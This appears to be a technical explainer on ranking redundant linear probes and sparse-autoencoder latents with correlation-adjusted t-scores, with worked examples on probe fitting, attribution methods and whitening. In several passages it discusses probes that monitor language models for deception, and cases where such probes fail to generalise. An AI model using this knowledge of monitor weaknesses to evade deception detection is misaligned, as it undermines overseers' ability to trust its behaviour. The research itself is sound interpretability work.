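# Ranking redundant linear probes with correlation-adjusted t-scores

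## What are linear probes, and why do many of them measure the same thing?

A linear probe is a weighted sum of the numbers inside a neural network, with weights chosen so that the sum is high when some concept is present in the input and low when it is absent. Researchers use probes to learn what information a language model holds at a given point in its computation, and to monitor models for deception and other unwanted behaviour. Fitting a probe takes little compute, so a project can easily end up with dozens of them for one concept, from different layers, datasets and random seeds. Many turn out to measure nearly the same thing, so ranking them by separate scores counts the same information several times. Geneticists face a similar problem with genes whose activity rises and falls together. Zuber and Strimmer (2009) proposed the correlation-adjusted t-score, or CAT score, for such genes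 in *Gene ranking and biomarker discovery under correlation*. It rates each gene after removing the correlations among all the genes.

Truth is a convenient example of a concept. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) ran statements of the form "The city of [city] is in [country]" through LLaMA-2 language models. These models split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer computes a vector of several thousand numbers, called an activation, for every token. In the 13-billion-parameter model, they took the layer 15 activation over the punctuation mark that ends the sentence. They had found that swapping in activations from a true statement around that point pushed the model toward answering "TRUE" about a false one. "The city of Toronto is in Canada" is a concept-present example, and "The city of Chicago is in Canada" is a concept-absent one. A probe for truth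 has one weight for each number in the activation h, and its output is the weighted sum w·h.

A probe's weights need not match the direction along which the network stores the concept. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes a concept's representation vector, which appears in the activation scaled by the concept's strength, from its probe vector, which recovers that strength from the activation. The representation vectors of two concepts can overlap heavily, and a probe for one still works if its weights are perpendicular to the representation vector of the other.

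For ranking purposes a feature is any single number computed from the activation, and a probe's output is only one kind. A neuron, meaning one coordinate of the activation itself, is another. It needs no fitting, but a single neuron usually mixes several unrelated concepts. The remaining kind is a latent of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a dictionary that rebuilds each activation from a few active units. As Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, write it, latent i has the value

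fᵢ = ReLU(W(h − b_d) + b_e)ᵢ

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, W is a learned weight matrix, and b_d and b_e are learned offsets. The autoencoder then approximates h by b_d plus the sum of fᵢdᵢ, where dᵢ is the direction that latent i contributes. SAE training uses no concept labels, whereas a probe depends on them from the start.

### Fitting a probe

The simplest recipe averages the activations of each class and subtracts. With μ₊ for the mean of the concept-present activations and μ₋ for the mean of the concept-absent ones, the difference-of-means probe is

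w = μ₊ − μ₋

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) corrects this direction for the way activations vary for reasons unrelated to the concept:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations after subtracting each one's class mean. If the activations varied equally in every direction, Σ would be a multiple of the identity matrix and the two recipes would agree. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) also makes this point.

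Logistic regression has no closed formula. It turns the weighted sum into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)), and a search procedure adjusts w and b to minimise the cross-entropy

−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

over the labelled examples, where y is 1 for concept-present and 0 for concept-absent. In practice a penalty on large weights usually accompanies it.

Marks and Tegmark describe a case in which the recipes give different directions. Suppose the network stores truth along one direction and an unrelated property along another that is not perpendicular to it. The difference of means points along the truth direction because the unrelated property averages out. Logistic regression tilts away from the truth direction, which reduces interference from the other property, and LDA tilts similarly because of the factor Σ⁻¹.

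The tilt can be large. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B conflicting instructions from the system prompt and the user, and fitted probes to predict which side the model would follow. At their best layers, the difference of means reached a balanced accuracy of 0.81, logistic regression 0.92 and LDA 0.97. The cosine between two weight vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Averaged over layers, its absolute value was 0.30 between LDA and logistic regression, 0.07 between logistic regression and the difference of means, and 0.02 between the difference of means and LDA. A classifier that used only the type of conflict and the style of the prompts already reached 0.80, so the difference-of-means probe may have found little else, and its figures call for some caution. LDA and logistic regression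 both did far better than 0.80, yet the average absolute cosine between their weights was still only 0.30.

### The t-score and correlation within classes

The usual way to grade a single feature is the t-score, the difference between its two class means divided by the standard error of that difference:

t = (m₊ − m₋) / (s √(1/n₊ + 1/n₋))

The m's are the feature's class means, the n's are the numbers of examples in each class, and s is the feature's standard deviation within a class. Suppose probe A scores 50 true and 50 false statements, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class and means 1 apart. The standard error is √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2, so t = 5. Probe B has the same means and spread, so it also gets t = 5.

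How much probe B adds to probe A depends on whether they make errors on the same statements. The within-class correlation measures this by correlating the probes' scores after subtracting each probe's mean score for each class. It is written ρ for a single pair and as the matrix P for a whole set of features. ρ is high if the same statements, such as those about an obscure city, lower both probes' scores, and near zero if the probes' errors are unrelated.

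LDA turns this into a measure of joint evidence. It rests on the assumption that the features follow a normal distribution in each class, with different means and the same covariance matrix Σ (now that of the ranked features). Zuber and Strimmer split that matrix into V, which holds the variances, and P, so that Σ = V^½ P V^½. With δ for the vector of differences between class means, the log-odds that an example x belongs to the concept-present class are

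δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − midpoint) + log(π₊/π₋)

where the midpoint lies halfway between the class means and the π's are the shares of the two classes. The squared separation of the classes, using all features together, is δᵀΣ⁻¹δ. For A and B this works out at 2/(1 + ρ). The last column below converts it into an AUROC, the probability that a random concept-present example outscores a random concept-absent one.

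| Within-class correlation of A and B | Squared separation of the pair | AUROC of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.79 |
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.76 |

A alone has a squared separation of 1 and an AUROC of 0.76. So at a correlation of 0.8, B adds about a ninth of what one would expect from its t-score.

Subtracting the class means before computing correlations matters because two features that track the same label rise and fall together across the dataset, even if their errors are independent. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) states that, for two classes of equal size, the total covariance equals the within-class covariance plus ¼δδᵀ, where δ is the difference between the class means. So if two features have independent errors, unit variance within each class and a gap of d between class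 means, their correlation over the whole dataset is (d²/4)/(1 + d²/4). This is 0.2 when d is 1 and 0.8 when d is 4.

Good probes sit toward the upper end of that range. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) fitted difference-of-means probes for deception at all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found AUROCs of at least 0.996 from layer 11 to layer 20. If scores are normally distributed, an AUROC of 0.996 means the class means are about 3.75 standard deviations apart. Two such probes would correlate at 0.78 over the whole dataset even if they had no errors in common. Discarding one as redundant because of that correlation would lose independent evidence.

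### Where redundant features come from

The most obvious reason many probes measure the same thing is that they read neighbouring layers. In a transformer, the architecture of current language models, each layer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream, so most of what one layer holds is still there at the next. *Hyperdimensional Probe* (2025) checks the upper half of the layers of the model OLMo-2 and finds that most of their activations are close to linear combinations of a few of them. Bajwa and Poesio's near-perfect accuracy at ten layers is consistent with this, although high accuracy at each layer does not by itself establish that the probes share errors.

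Comparing the probes' weights would not reveal that they measure the same thing. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), the absolute cosine between a concept's directions at two layers falls from about 0.5 when the layers are two apart to near the level of random vectors when they are eight apart. One method of constructing the directions was an exception and gave a similar direction across layers.

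At a fixed layer, different training choices produce many candidate probes. Bajwa and Poesio crossed two fitting methods with several ways of combining tokens, which gave five probes for each behaviour, one of them an average over three random seeds. On held-out deception examples built like the training data, three of the five reached an AUROC of 1.000. On role-playing dialogues, where the lie was in the answer rather than in the system prompt, none exceeded 0.706. Probes that look interchangeable on one dataset can behave differently on another, so measured redundancy depends on the data as well as the probes. Changing the random seed can add many more copies. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes training 100 seeds of a probe and keeping the one with the lowest validation loss.

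Probes trained on different samples or datasets also overlap, even when their weights differ. Activations vary mostly along a small number of directions, and weights along the others hardly affect a probe's output. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) puts the effective number of dimensions in its data below 100, out of 8,192. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) trained ten toxicity probes, each on 500 examples from the same distribution, and takes their average cosine of 0.25 as evidence of substantially different decision boundaries, but the cosine alone doesn't show this.

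In the same study, probes trained on any one of five types of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) worked well on the others, but nearly all failed on sycophantic lies, where a model changes its answer to agree with the user. Ying and colleagues also trained a probe on all the domains, removed its direction from the activations, trained another, and repeated this several times. The first five directions were perpendicular to one another, and each classified truth accurately across domains.

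A cosine weighted by the covariance of the test data predicted how well probes transferred from one dataset to another. It accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 56% for the plain cosine. The weighted cosine of two probes is the correlation between their outputs. The study used the total covariance, which includes the part due to the shared label. Using the within-class covariance instead gives the within-class correlation, which is the right quantity for judging whether two probes share errors.

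SAE latents add another source of redundancy, because a dictionary can divide one concept among several latents. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into separate latents for commas, periods and question marks. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) model this kind of split as a set of latents that share the same decoder direction dᵢ but never fire together, because each fires on a different portion of the inputs.

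Such pieces are redundant only in that they share a name. Suppose the three punctuation latents fire equally often, always at the same strength, and never without punctuation. Their pairwise within-class correlation is then −0.5. Each misses two thirds of the punctuation, so all three are needed to detect all of it. Near-copies of a probe, by contrast, have a strong positive correlation, and a second copy adds little. A count of "features for this concept" would not distinguish these two cases.

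### Two ways of counting too much

Suppose probe A has four near-copies. All five probes have t = 5, and every pair has a within-class correlation of 0.8. A sixth probe, C, has a gap of 0.8 standard deviations, which gives t = 4, and its errors are independent of the other probes' errors.

Overcounting can make the total evidence too large. If the five copies are treated as independent, their combined squared separation is 5, but the correct value is 5/(1 + 4 × 0.8), or 1.19. The same error affects how individual statements are classified. If the two classes are equally common and each copy reads 0.5 above its midpoint on a statement, naive Bayes, which ignores correlation, adds up log-odds of 2.5, or 12 to 1 in favour of "true". LDA gives 0.6, or less than 2 to 1. If C reads 1 below its midpoint on the same statement, it contributes −0.8. Naive Bayes then totals 1.7 and still classifies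 the statement as true, while LDA totals −0.2 and classifies it as false.

Overcounting can also fill the top of a ranked list with copies. Sorted by t-score, the five copies take the first five places and C comes sixth. Keeping the top two gives a squared separation of 1.11, whereas keeping A and C would give 1.64.

Solving one problem doesn't necessarily solve the other. LDA weighs the joint evidence correctly however many copies of a probe it receives, but the list of t-scores stays just as crowded. Deleting near-copies clears the list, but any correlation among the remaining probes still inflates a total that treats them as independent. Inflated evidence is the main risk for a monitor that pools the outputs of many probes, while the crowded list is a bigger problem for a researcher who has time to examine ten latents by hand.

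## How are probes and features ranked today, and what does redundancy do to the rankings?

Most rankings in interpretability research score each feature separately against the concept's labels, so copies of a feature may all rank high. Researchers often then fit a small classifier to the top-ranked features, and the classifier may keep only one of the copies, more or less by chance. Attribution methods instead start from one output of the network and divide the credit for it among the features, so copies may share a single feature's credit.

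### Scoring features one at a time

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for individual neurons that respond to a concept. They tested over 100 concepts, such as whether a text is in French, in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They list three scoring rules from earlier work: the absolute difference between a neuron's class means; mutual information, which measures how much a neuron's value reduces uncertainty about the label; and the size of a neuron's weight in a probe with an L1 penalty, which grows with the absolute size of each weight. Their own methods also began by discarding the neurons with small mean differences, because that step takes little compute.

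The mean difference is still a common first step for SAE latents. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, give each latent the score

|m₊ − m₋|

and keep the k latents with the highest scores. This is the top half of the t-score, without the division by the standard error, so it depends on a latent's scale. Suppose a rare latent fires at strength 50 on a tenth of the concept-present examples, a steady latent fires at strength 4 on all of them, and neither ever fires on a concept-absent example. The rare latent has a mean difference of 5 and the steady latent 4. Yet the steady latent classifies every example correctly, while the rare one misses nine tenths of the concept-present examples.

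Some newer work rescales the latents before ranking them. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) converts each latent to z-scores, so that all have the same overall spread, and then keeps between 16 and 256 latents by mean difference. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, studies an image generator and scores each latent by its share of the total activation in image regions that show the concept, minus its share in regions that show other concepts. This corrects for how active the whole dictionary is, but a latent that fires strongly still has an advantage over one that fires weakly.

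AUROC avoids this problem because it depends only on the order of a feature's values. The steady latent has an AUROC of 1, and the rare latent has an AUROC of 0.55. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) ranks latents by both AUROC and mean difference on one set of data, then scores the candidates again on a separate set.

The second set matters because some latents in a large dictionary will score high by chance. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) trained dictionaries of 73,728 latents. If that many latents had nothing to do with a concept, and their t-scores were independent and normally distributed, the largest would typically be about 4.4 in absolute size. That is close to the t-score of 5 for Probe A, which does separate true from false statements.

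Testing on new data from the same source will not expose a spurious pattern that is also in the original data. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that distinguished AI-written from human text with an AUROC of 0.82. It fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation, and the AI-written texts in the dataset were more likely to end in a full stop. Another latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after translation into French.

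All of these scores are computed one feature at a time, so exact copies get identical scores and rank equally high. The pieces of a divided concept, however, rank too low. The three punctuation latents from before each fire on a third of the punctuation, so each has an AUROC of only 0.67, although their sum has an AUROC of 1. A single noisy latent with an AUROC of 0.70 would outrank all three.

### Ranking by the weights of a joint fit

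Logistic regression with an L1 penalty adds c(|w₁| + |w₂| + …) to the cross-entropy, where c sets the penalty's strength. The penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero, and researchers then rank the remaining features by the size of their weights.

If two features are identical, the classifier's output depends only on the sum of their weights. Weights of (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) therefore give the same output on every example. The L1 penalty is also the same, since 1 + 0 = 0.5 + 0.5, so the fitting algorithm determines which solution is chosen. A solver that starts at zero and fully adjusts one weight at a time puts all the weight on the copy it reaches first, while one that moves all weights together along the gradient keeps the two equal. With near-copies, the L1 penalty tends to favour whichever fits the sample slightly better, and a new sample can reverse the choice.

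An L2 penalty (on squared weights) makes exact copies of a feature share the weight equally, because the penalty is 1 for weights of (1, 0) but only 0.5 for (0.5, 0.5). Each of five copies then gets a fifth of the weight the feature would get alone.

Sharing weight among redundant features can push good ones down the ranking. The six probes from before are A, its four near-copies and the independent probe C. With only A and C in the set, LDA gives A a weight of 1 and C a weight of 0.8. Adding the four near-copies cuts A's weight to 0.24 and leaves C's at 0.8, so C now ranks first, even though A itself hasn't changed.

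*Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* ranks each latent by its median position across several fits rather than by its raw L1 weight, which is biased and depends on how many features enter the fit. Latents with consistently large weights therefore rank higher. This should make the ranking more stable for distinct features, but it doesn't help much with copies. If the solver favours the same copy every time, the median reflects an arbitrary choice, and if the choice alternates, every copy's median position gets worse.

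The ranking also matters when removing a concept. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, rank latents by their probe weights for a class of images, delete the top ones and measure how far the probe's accuracy falls. If several copies of a latent share the weight for a class, some may rank too low to be deleted and keep the accuracy up.

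### Probes restricted to k features

A k-sparse probe is a linear probe with at most k non-zero weights. Finding the best one means searching over sets of features, and a dictionary of 16,384 latents contains about 10¹⁹ sets of five. Gurnee and colleagues propose two ways to search. Adaptive thresholding fits a probe, keeps the features with the largest weights, refits with fewer features and repeats. Optimal sparse probing can find a provably best set, but it is only practical for small k. Much of the work on SAEs uses a simpler method, fitting a probe to the top k latents by mean difference.

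A search over whole sets handles copies well when k is small. For k = 2, it would choose C and any one of the five similar probes, but the other four would get no rank. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a sparse probe can miss important neurons that are redundant in the data, and recommend repeatedly removing the neurons already found and searching again.

Choosing k by accuracy doesn't fix a ranking full of copies. Baker keeps the smallest k, up to 64, at which a probe on the top k latents reaches 95% of the accuracy of a probe on all the latents. Applied to the six probes in order of t-score, with two equally common classes, this rule would keep all six. The full set has an accuracy of 0.751, so the target is 0.713. One copy reaches 0.692 and all five together reach only 0.707, so the target can't be reached without C, which ranks last. A and C alone would reach 0.739.

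How accuracy changes with k gives some information about redundancy. Near-copies add almost nothing, so the curve is nearly flat until a different feature enters. The three punctuation latents raise the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.83 and then to 1. But a rising curve can have other causes. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that each fired on "social security" and on many unrelated phrases, and only the sum of the three separated the phrase almost perfectly from others. A concept such as "living female soccer player" could also need three neurons, one for each part. To recognise a concept split into separate cases, Gurnee and colleagues recommend checking whether the neurons ever fire on the same examples.

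Kantamneni and colleagues ran the largest test of k-sparse probes on SAE latents, now known as SAE-Probes. It has 113 yes-or-no tasks, including detecting front-page headlines and ungrammatical sentences. For each task, they took the activation from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B at the last token of the prompt, chose 16 or 128 latents by mean difference, and fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty. They compared these probes with five standard classifiers trained on the raw activations.

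They then imitated a researcher who picks the method with the best validation AUROC for each task. With SAE probes among the options, this researcher would choose one on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUROC would fall slightly. SAE probes beat the competitors on only 2.2% of the datasets, and they had no consistent advantage when data was scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong. Since every SAE probe used latents ranked by mean difference, the result depends on the ranking as well as the dictionaries. Larger values of k worked better. This could be because copies take up some of the k places or because concepts are spread over many latents, but the comparison can't distinguish these explanations.

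The tasks have since become a benchmark for SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) compared six SAE benchmarks and found this one the most reliable. For one SAE, average accuracy was 0.763 with a single latent and 0.800 with five, and rerunning with new random seeds changed these figures by about 0.001 or 0.002.

Chanin also trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from known features. The accuracy of k-sparse probes for single features had a rank correlation with how well each SAE recovered the true features of 0.70 at k = 1 and 0.76 at k = 4. The correlation fell to 0.49 at k = 16, where probe accuracy was above 0.99 for almost every SAE even though recovery ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A probe that combines 16 latents can apparently detect a feature accurately even when the SAE divides or mixes the features.

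Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs whose encoder or decoder directions stayed at or near their random starting values. These SAEs scored 0.69 on sparse probing, against 0.72 for fully trained ones. A latent can therefore rank high for a concept without being a feature that the SAE learned from the network.

### Dividing credit among features

Attribution methods estimate how much each feature's value xᵢ contributed, on a given input, to a number F that the network computes, such as its score for answering "TRUE" minus its score for "FALSE". Four are common.

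- Gradient times activation multiplies xᵢ by ∂F/∂xᵢ, the rate at which F changes with the feature. This estimates how far F would fall if the feature dropped to zero.
- Integrated gradients averages ∂F/∂xᵢ along a straight line from a baseline, often zero, to the actual input. It then multiplies the average by the feature's distance from the baseline. The attributions add up to the total change in F.
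- Attribution patching estimates what would happen if the feature took the value xᵢ′ that it has on another input, for instance a false statement instead of a true one. The estimate is (xᵢ′ − xᵢ) ∂F/∂xᵢ. A single gradient calculation covers all the features, which saves a separate run for each.
- Shapley values, from game theory, start at the baseline and switch features to their actual values one at a time. A feature's Shapley value is the change in F when it is switched, averaged over every possible order. The number of orders grows so fast that researchers usually sample them.

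Suppose two features are exact copies and both equal 1 on some input. The table shows each copy's attribution for three ways of computing F, with a baseline or replacement value of 0.

| Method | F = x₁ | F = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ | F = the smaller of x₁ + x₂ and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
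| Attribution patching | −1 and 0 | −0.5 and −0.5 | 0 and 0 |
| Shapley values | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The weights (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) give the same F on every input, because x₁ and x₂ are always equal. But all four methods give x₂ no credit under the first weights and half the credit under the second. Attributions depend on how the computation uses the features, so two features with the same information can get very different amounts of credit.

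In the last column, either copy is enough to bring F to its limit of 1. Both together are past the limit, so a small change in either has no effect and the gradient is zero. Methods that rely on the gradient at that point give both copies a score of zero. Switching off one copy also has no effect, because the other keeps F at 1. Integrated gradients and Shapley values avoid this by also evaluating F on inputs where the copies are weaker or absent.

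One version of Shapley values fills in missing features with values predicted from the known ones. Either copy can then be predicted exactly from the other, so each gets half the credit whether the weights are (1, 0) or (0.5, 0.5). The drawback is that x₂ gets credit even when its weight is 0.

Shapley values can also divide up the evidence about a concept if F is replaced with the squared separation that a newly fitted LDA classifier achieves with each set of features. For the six probes, the Shapley values are 0.64 for C and 0.24 each for A and its near-copies. The total is correct, but A and its near-copies all rank below C, even though any one of them would rank above C without the others.

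For an SAE, the gradient for latent i is the gradient of F with respect to the activation, multiplied by the latent's direction dᵢ. Latents that share a direction therefore have the same gradient, and gradient times activation divides the credit according to how strongly each one fires. If they never fire together, one gets all the credit on each input. Zhang and Wang describe how an SAE might have separate latents for colour in different contexts, such as text with gendered language. The attribution would then go to colour in that context, although the network may be using colour regardless of context.

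### Redundancy and instability in SAE dictionaries

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a simple test for duplicate latents, which looks for pairs whose decoder directions have a high cosine. Zhang and Wang ran this test on more than 600 SAEs and counted a pair as redundant if the cosine was at least 0.7. Dominant latents are those that account for the largest share of total activation. In the median SAE, the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners per latent as the average active latent. Dominant latents often fire strongly, so a ranking by raw mean difference may well favour the part of the dictionary with the most duplicates.

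Two latents with a high decoder cosine can fire at different places. Among the pairs with similar directions, 21.5% fired at largely separate positions in the text. In one SAE, a latent for "the" fired 316 times and a latent for possessives such as "whose" fired 57 times, but they fired together only 7 times. Zhang and Wang then added each latent's direction to the activations at places where neither latent was firing. The two directions changed the network's output in very similar ways (the cosine between their effects was 0.943), but a probe would need both latents to detect all the places where either fires.

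In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) train a dictionary with a penalty on similar directions that applies only when both are active on the same input. This discourages near-copies but does not penalise similar directions for parts of a concept that never appear together.

Concepts can also divide unevenly through absorption, where a latent for a general concept doesn't fire on some cases because a more specific latent fires instead. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives the example of a latent for words that start with L, which may not fire on "lion" if "lion" has its own latent. Absorption lowers the general latent's AUROC for its concept, and a probe needs the specific latents to cover the missed cases.

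The cosine test can miss absorption. In Suvorikova and colleagues' formal model, the general and specific features have perpendicular directions, and the absorbing latent combines the two. If the general feature is c times as strong as the specific one, the cosine between the combined direction and the general one is c/√(1 + c²). The cosine reaches 0.7 only when c is at least about 0.98, so the test detects the overlap only if the general feature is at least roughly as strong as the specific one.

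A smaller dictionary would not necessarily be easier to rank. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that a dictionary with too few latents can merge correlated features into one, which researchers call hedging. Wording also affects which latents fire. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) found that adding compatible adjectives to a noun, as in "yellow shovel", switches off some of the latents that fire on the noun alone.

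The random seed used in training also changes which latents are available to rank. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, with different seeds, and matched their latents one to one. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched it to the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The two dictionaries shared 42% of their latents for Pythia 160M, a small model, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, where each dictionary had 131,000 latents. When they compared nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a dictionary had no match in any of the others. Many of the unmatched latents still had clear interpretations, so a latent with a plausible description may not appear again under another seed.

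Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, report more stability than Paulo and Belrose. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries on average. The two sets of results are not directly comparable, because the newer test compares decoder directions only and uses smaller dictionaries. Most latents reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group almost never did. These unstable latents fired less than half as often as the stable ones, and removing them did much less damage to the SAE's reconstruction. If high-ranking latents are mostly stable, a top-ten list may be more repeatable than the 30% figure suggests, though a list for a rare concept may not be.

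The unstable latents had different individual directions in different runs, but together they covered nearly the same part of the activation space, so they were not simply noise. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. Some concepts, such as the days of the week, lie along a curve in the activation space rather than a single direction. An SAE can cover the curve with several latents, and different seeds can divide it in different but equally valid ways. Two dictionaries could then give different top-ten lists for a concept even if their latents together separated the classes equally well.

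## How is the correlation-adjusted t-score computed?

The CAT score takes the joint evidence that LDA finds in a set of correlated features and divides it among the individual features. To compute it, a researcher calculates the usual t-scores, estimates the within-class correlation matrix P, and multiplies the t-scores by the inverse square root of P.

### From the LDA formula to a score

With δ again for the differences between class means, LDA gives an example x the log-odds

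δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − midpoint) + log(π₊/π₋)

Splitting Σ into variances V and correlations P turns Σ⁻¹ into V^−½ P⁻¹ V^−½. Zuber and Strimmer then write P⁻¹ as P^−½ times P^−½, and put one of these factors with the class means and the other with the example:

ω = P^−½ V^−½ δ

z(x) = P^−½ V^−½ (x − midpoint)

log-odds = ω·z(x) + log(π₊/π₋)

Multiplying by V^−½ divides each feature by its within-class standard deviation. Multiplying by P^−½, the symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues whose square is P⁻¹, then makes the entries of z(x) uncorrelated within each class, with unit variance. Decorrelated feature i adds ωᵢzᵢ(x) to the log-odds. Since ωᵢ is the same for every example, it measures the feature's overall importance.

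The last step puts ω on the scale of a t-score, which depends on the number of examples in each class:

CAT = ω / √(1/n₊ + 1/n₋) = P^−½ t

Here t is the vector of ordinary t-scores. If the features are uncorrelated, P is the identity matrix and the CAT scores equal the t-scores.

### A worked example

In this example, probe A from before (t = 5, standard deviation 1) has mean outputs of 2 on the 50 true statements and 1 on the 50 false ones. A weaker probe, D, has means of 7 and 4 and a standard deviation of 5. The within-class covariance of the two probes' outputs is 3.

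The correlation is 3/(1 × 5) = 0.6. The factor √(1/50 + 1/50) is 0.2, so D's t-score is 3/(5 × 0.2) = 3. With only two features, P^−½ has the same number a in both diagonal positions and the same number b in the other two:

a = ½ (1/√(1 + ρ) + 1/√(1 − ρ)) = 1.186

b = ½ (1/√(1 + ρ) − 1/√(1 − ρ)) = −0.395

The CAT scores follow directly:

CAT for A = 1.186 × 5 − 0.395 × 3 = 4.74

CAT for D = 1.186 × 3 − 0.395 × 5 = 1.58

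The adjustment takes about 5% off A's score and nearly half off D's.

We can use the same numbers to classify a statement. Suppose A outputs 2.5 and D outputs 8.5, which are 1 and 0.6 standard deviations above their midpoints. Multiplying these distances by P^−½ gives z values of 0.949 for A and 0.316 for D. The weights ω are 0.2 times the CAT scores and, for this statement, happen to equal the z values. Each probe adds ω times z to the log-odds, which is 0.949² = 0.9 for A and 0.316² = 0.1 for D. The total is 1, so the odds are about 2.7 to 1 in favour of "true".

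### Why divide the correlations equally?

LDA classifies examples the same way however Σ⁻¹ is divided between the weights and the data, so dividing P⁻¹ equally needs a separate justification. One alternative is to put all of Σ⁻¹ into the weights, which gives LDA's own weights, Σ⁻¹δ. Ahdesmäki and Strimmer (2010), in *Feature Selection in Omics Prediction Problems Using Cat Scores and False Nondiscovery Rate Control*, object that without correlation these weights would be mean differences divided by variances, not t-scores. The weights would also depend on the units of each probe's output. Multiplying the output by 10 would divide the probe's weight by 10 without making the probe less informative.

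Another alternative is to standardise the features, then put all of P⁻¹ into the weights. This avoids the problem with units, but the squared scores no longer add up to Hotelling's T², the squared separation of the classes on the scale of squared t-scores. If probes A and B from before, each with t = 5, have a correlation of 0.5, then T² is 33.3. The CAT scores are 4.08 each and their squares add up to 33.3, whereas P⁻¹t gives scores of 3.33 each, whose squares add up to only 22.2.

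Because of the equal division, a feature can earn a score even if it adds nothing to the others. For example, probe D's class means are 0.6 standard deviations apart, exactly the gap its correlation of 0.6 with A would produce, so LDA gives it a weight of zero. If D had output 2.5 instead of 8.5 for the statement above, the contributions would have been 1.35 from A and −0.35 from D, and the log-odds would still have been 1. Yet D gets a tenth of the total squared score, and A loses the same amount.

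In statistics, "proper exclusion" is the requirement that a feature with zero weight receive no credit. Zuber and Strimmer (2011), in *High-Dimensional Regression and Variable Selection Using CAR Scores*, acknowledge that their method violates it. In one of their simulations, a variable with a regression coefficient of zero has a correlation of 0.36 with the outcome and an adjusted score of 0.15. They defend this by arguing that the variable is informative about the outcome and may be useful for prediction. That makes sense if probe A might be unavailable, but D adds nothing for someone who already has A.

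Decorrelation can also give a nonzero score to a feature whose class means are equal. If D had a t-score of 0, its CAT score would be −0.395 × 5 = −1.98. D would then be a suppressor, a feature that helps only because subtracting it cancels some of the noise in A. Ahdesmäki and Strimmer expect little correlation between features that differ between the classes and features that don't, so they think decorrelation will rarely mix the two. That assumption is less safe for a neural network, where activations vary mostly along a small number of directions and unrelated probes can easily share noise.

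### Why this form of whitening?

The transformation from x to z(x) is a form of whitening, which linearly transforms features so that they are uncorrelated and have unit variance. Infinitely many transformations do this, because rotating whitened features leaves them white. Rotating ω and z(x) together changes the individual scores but not the log-odds.

Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015) compare five common whitening methods in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation* and call the one behind the CAT score ZCA-cor. The table shows the scores each method gives probes A and D, with two versions of Cholesky whitening because its result depends on the order of the features. The squares of each pair of scores add up to 25, apart from rounding.

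| Whitening method | Scores |
|---|---|
| ZCA-cor (standardise, then multiply by P^−½) | 4.74 for A, 1.58 for D |
| ZCA (multiply the raw outputs by Σ^−½) | 4.29 for A, 2.57 for D |
| PCA-cor (principal components of the standardised outputs) | 4.47 for the sum of A and D, 2.24 for their difference |
| PCA (principal components of the raw outputs) | 3.08 for a component that is mostly D, 3.94 for one that is mostly A |
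| Cholesky, leaving A unchanged | 5 for A, 0 for D |
| Cholesky, leaving D unchanged | 4 for A, 3 for D |

The PCA methods score combinations of probes rather than individual probes. Cholesky whitening requires choosing an order for the probes, and ZCA's scores change with the units of D's output. ZCA-cor has none of these problems.

Kessy and colleagues also prove that ZCA-cor keeps the whitened features as close as possible to the standardised originals. For d features, the expected squared distance between the two sets is

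2d − 2 × (the sum of the correlations between each whitened feature and its original)

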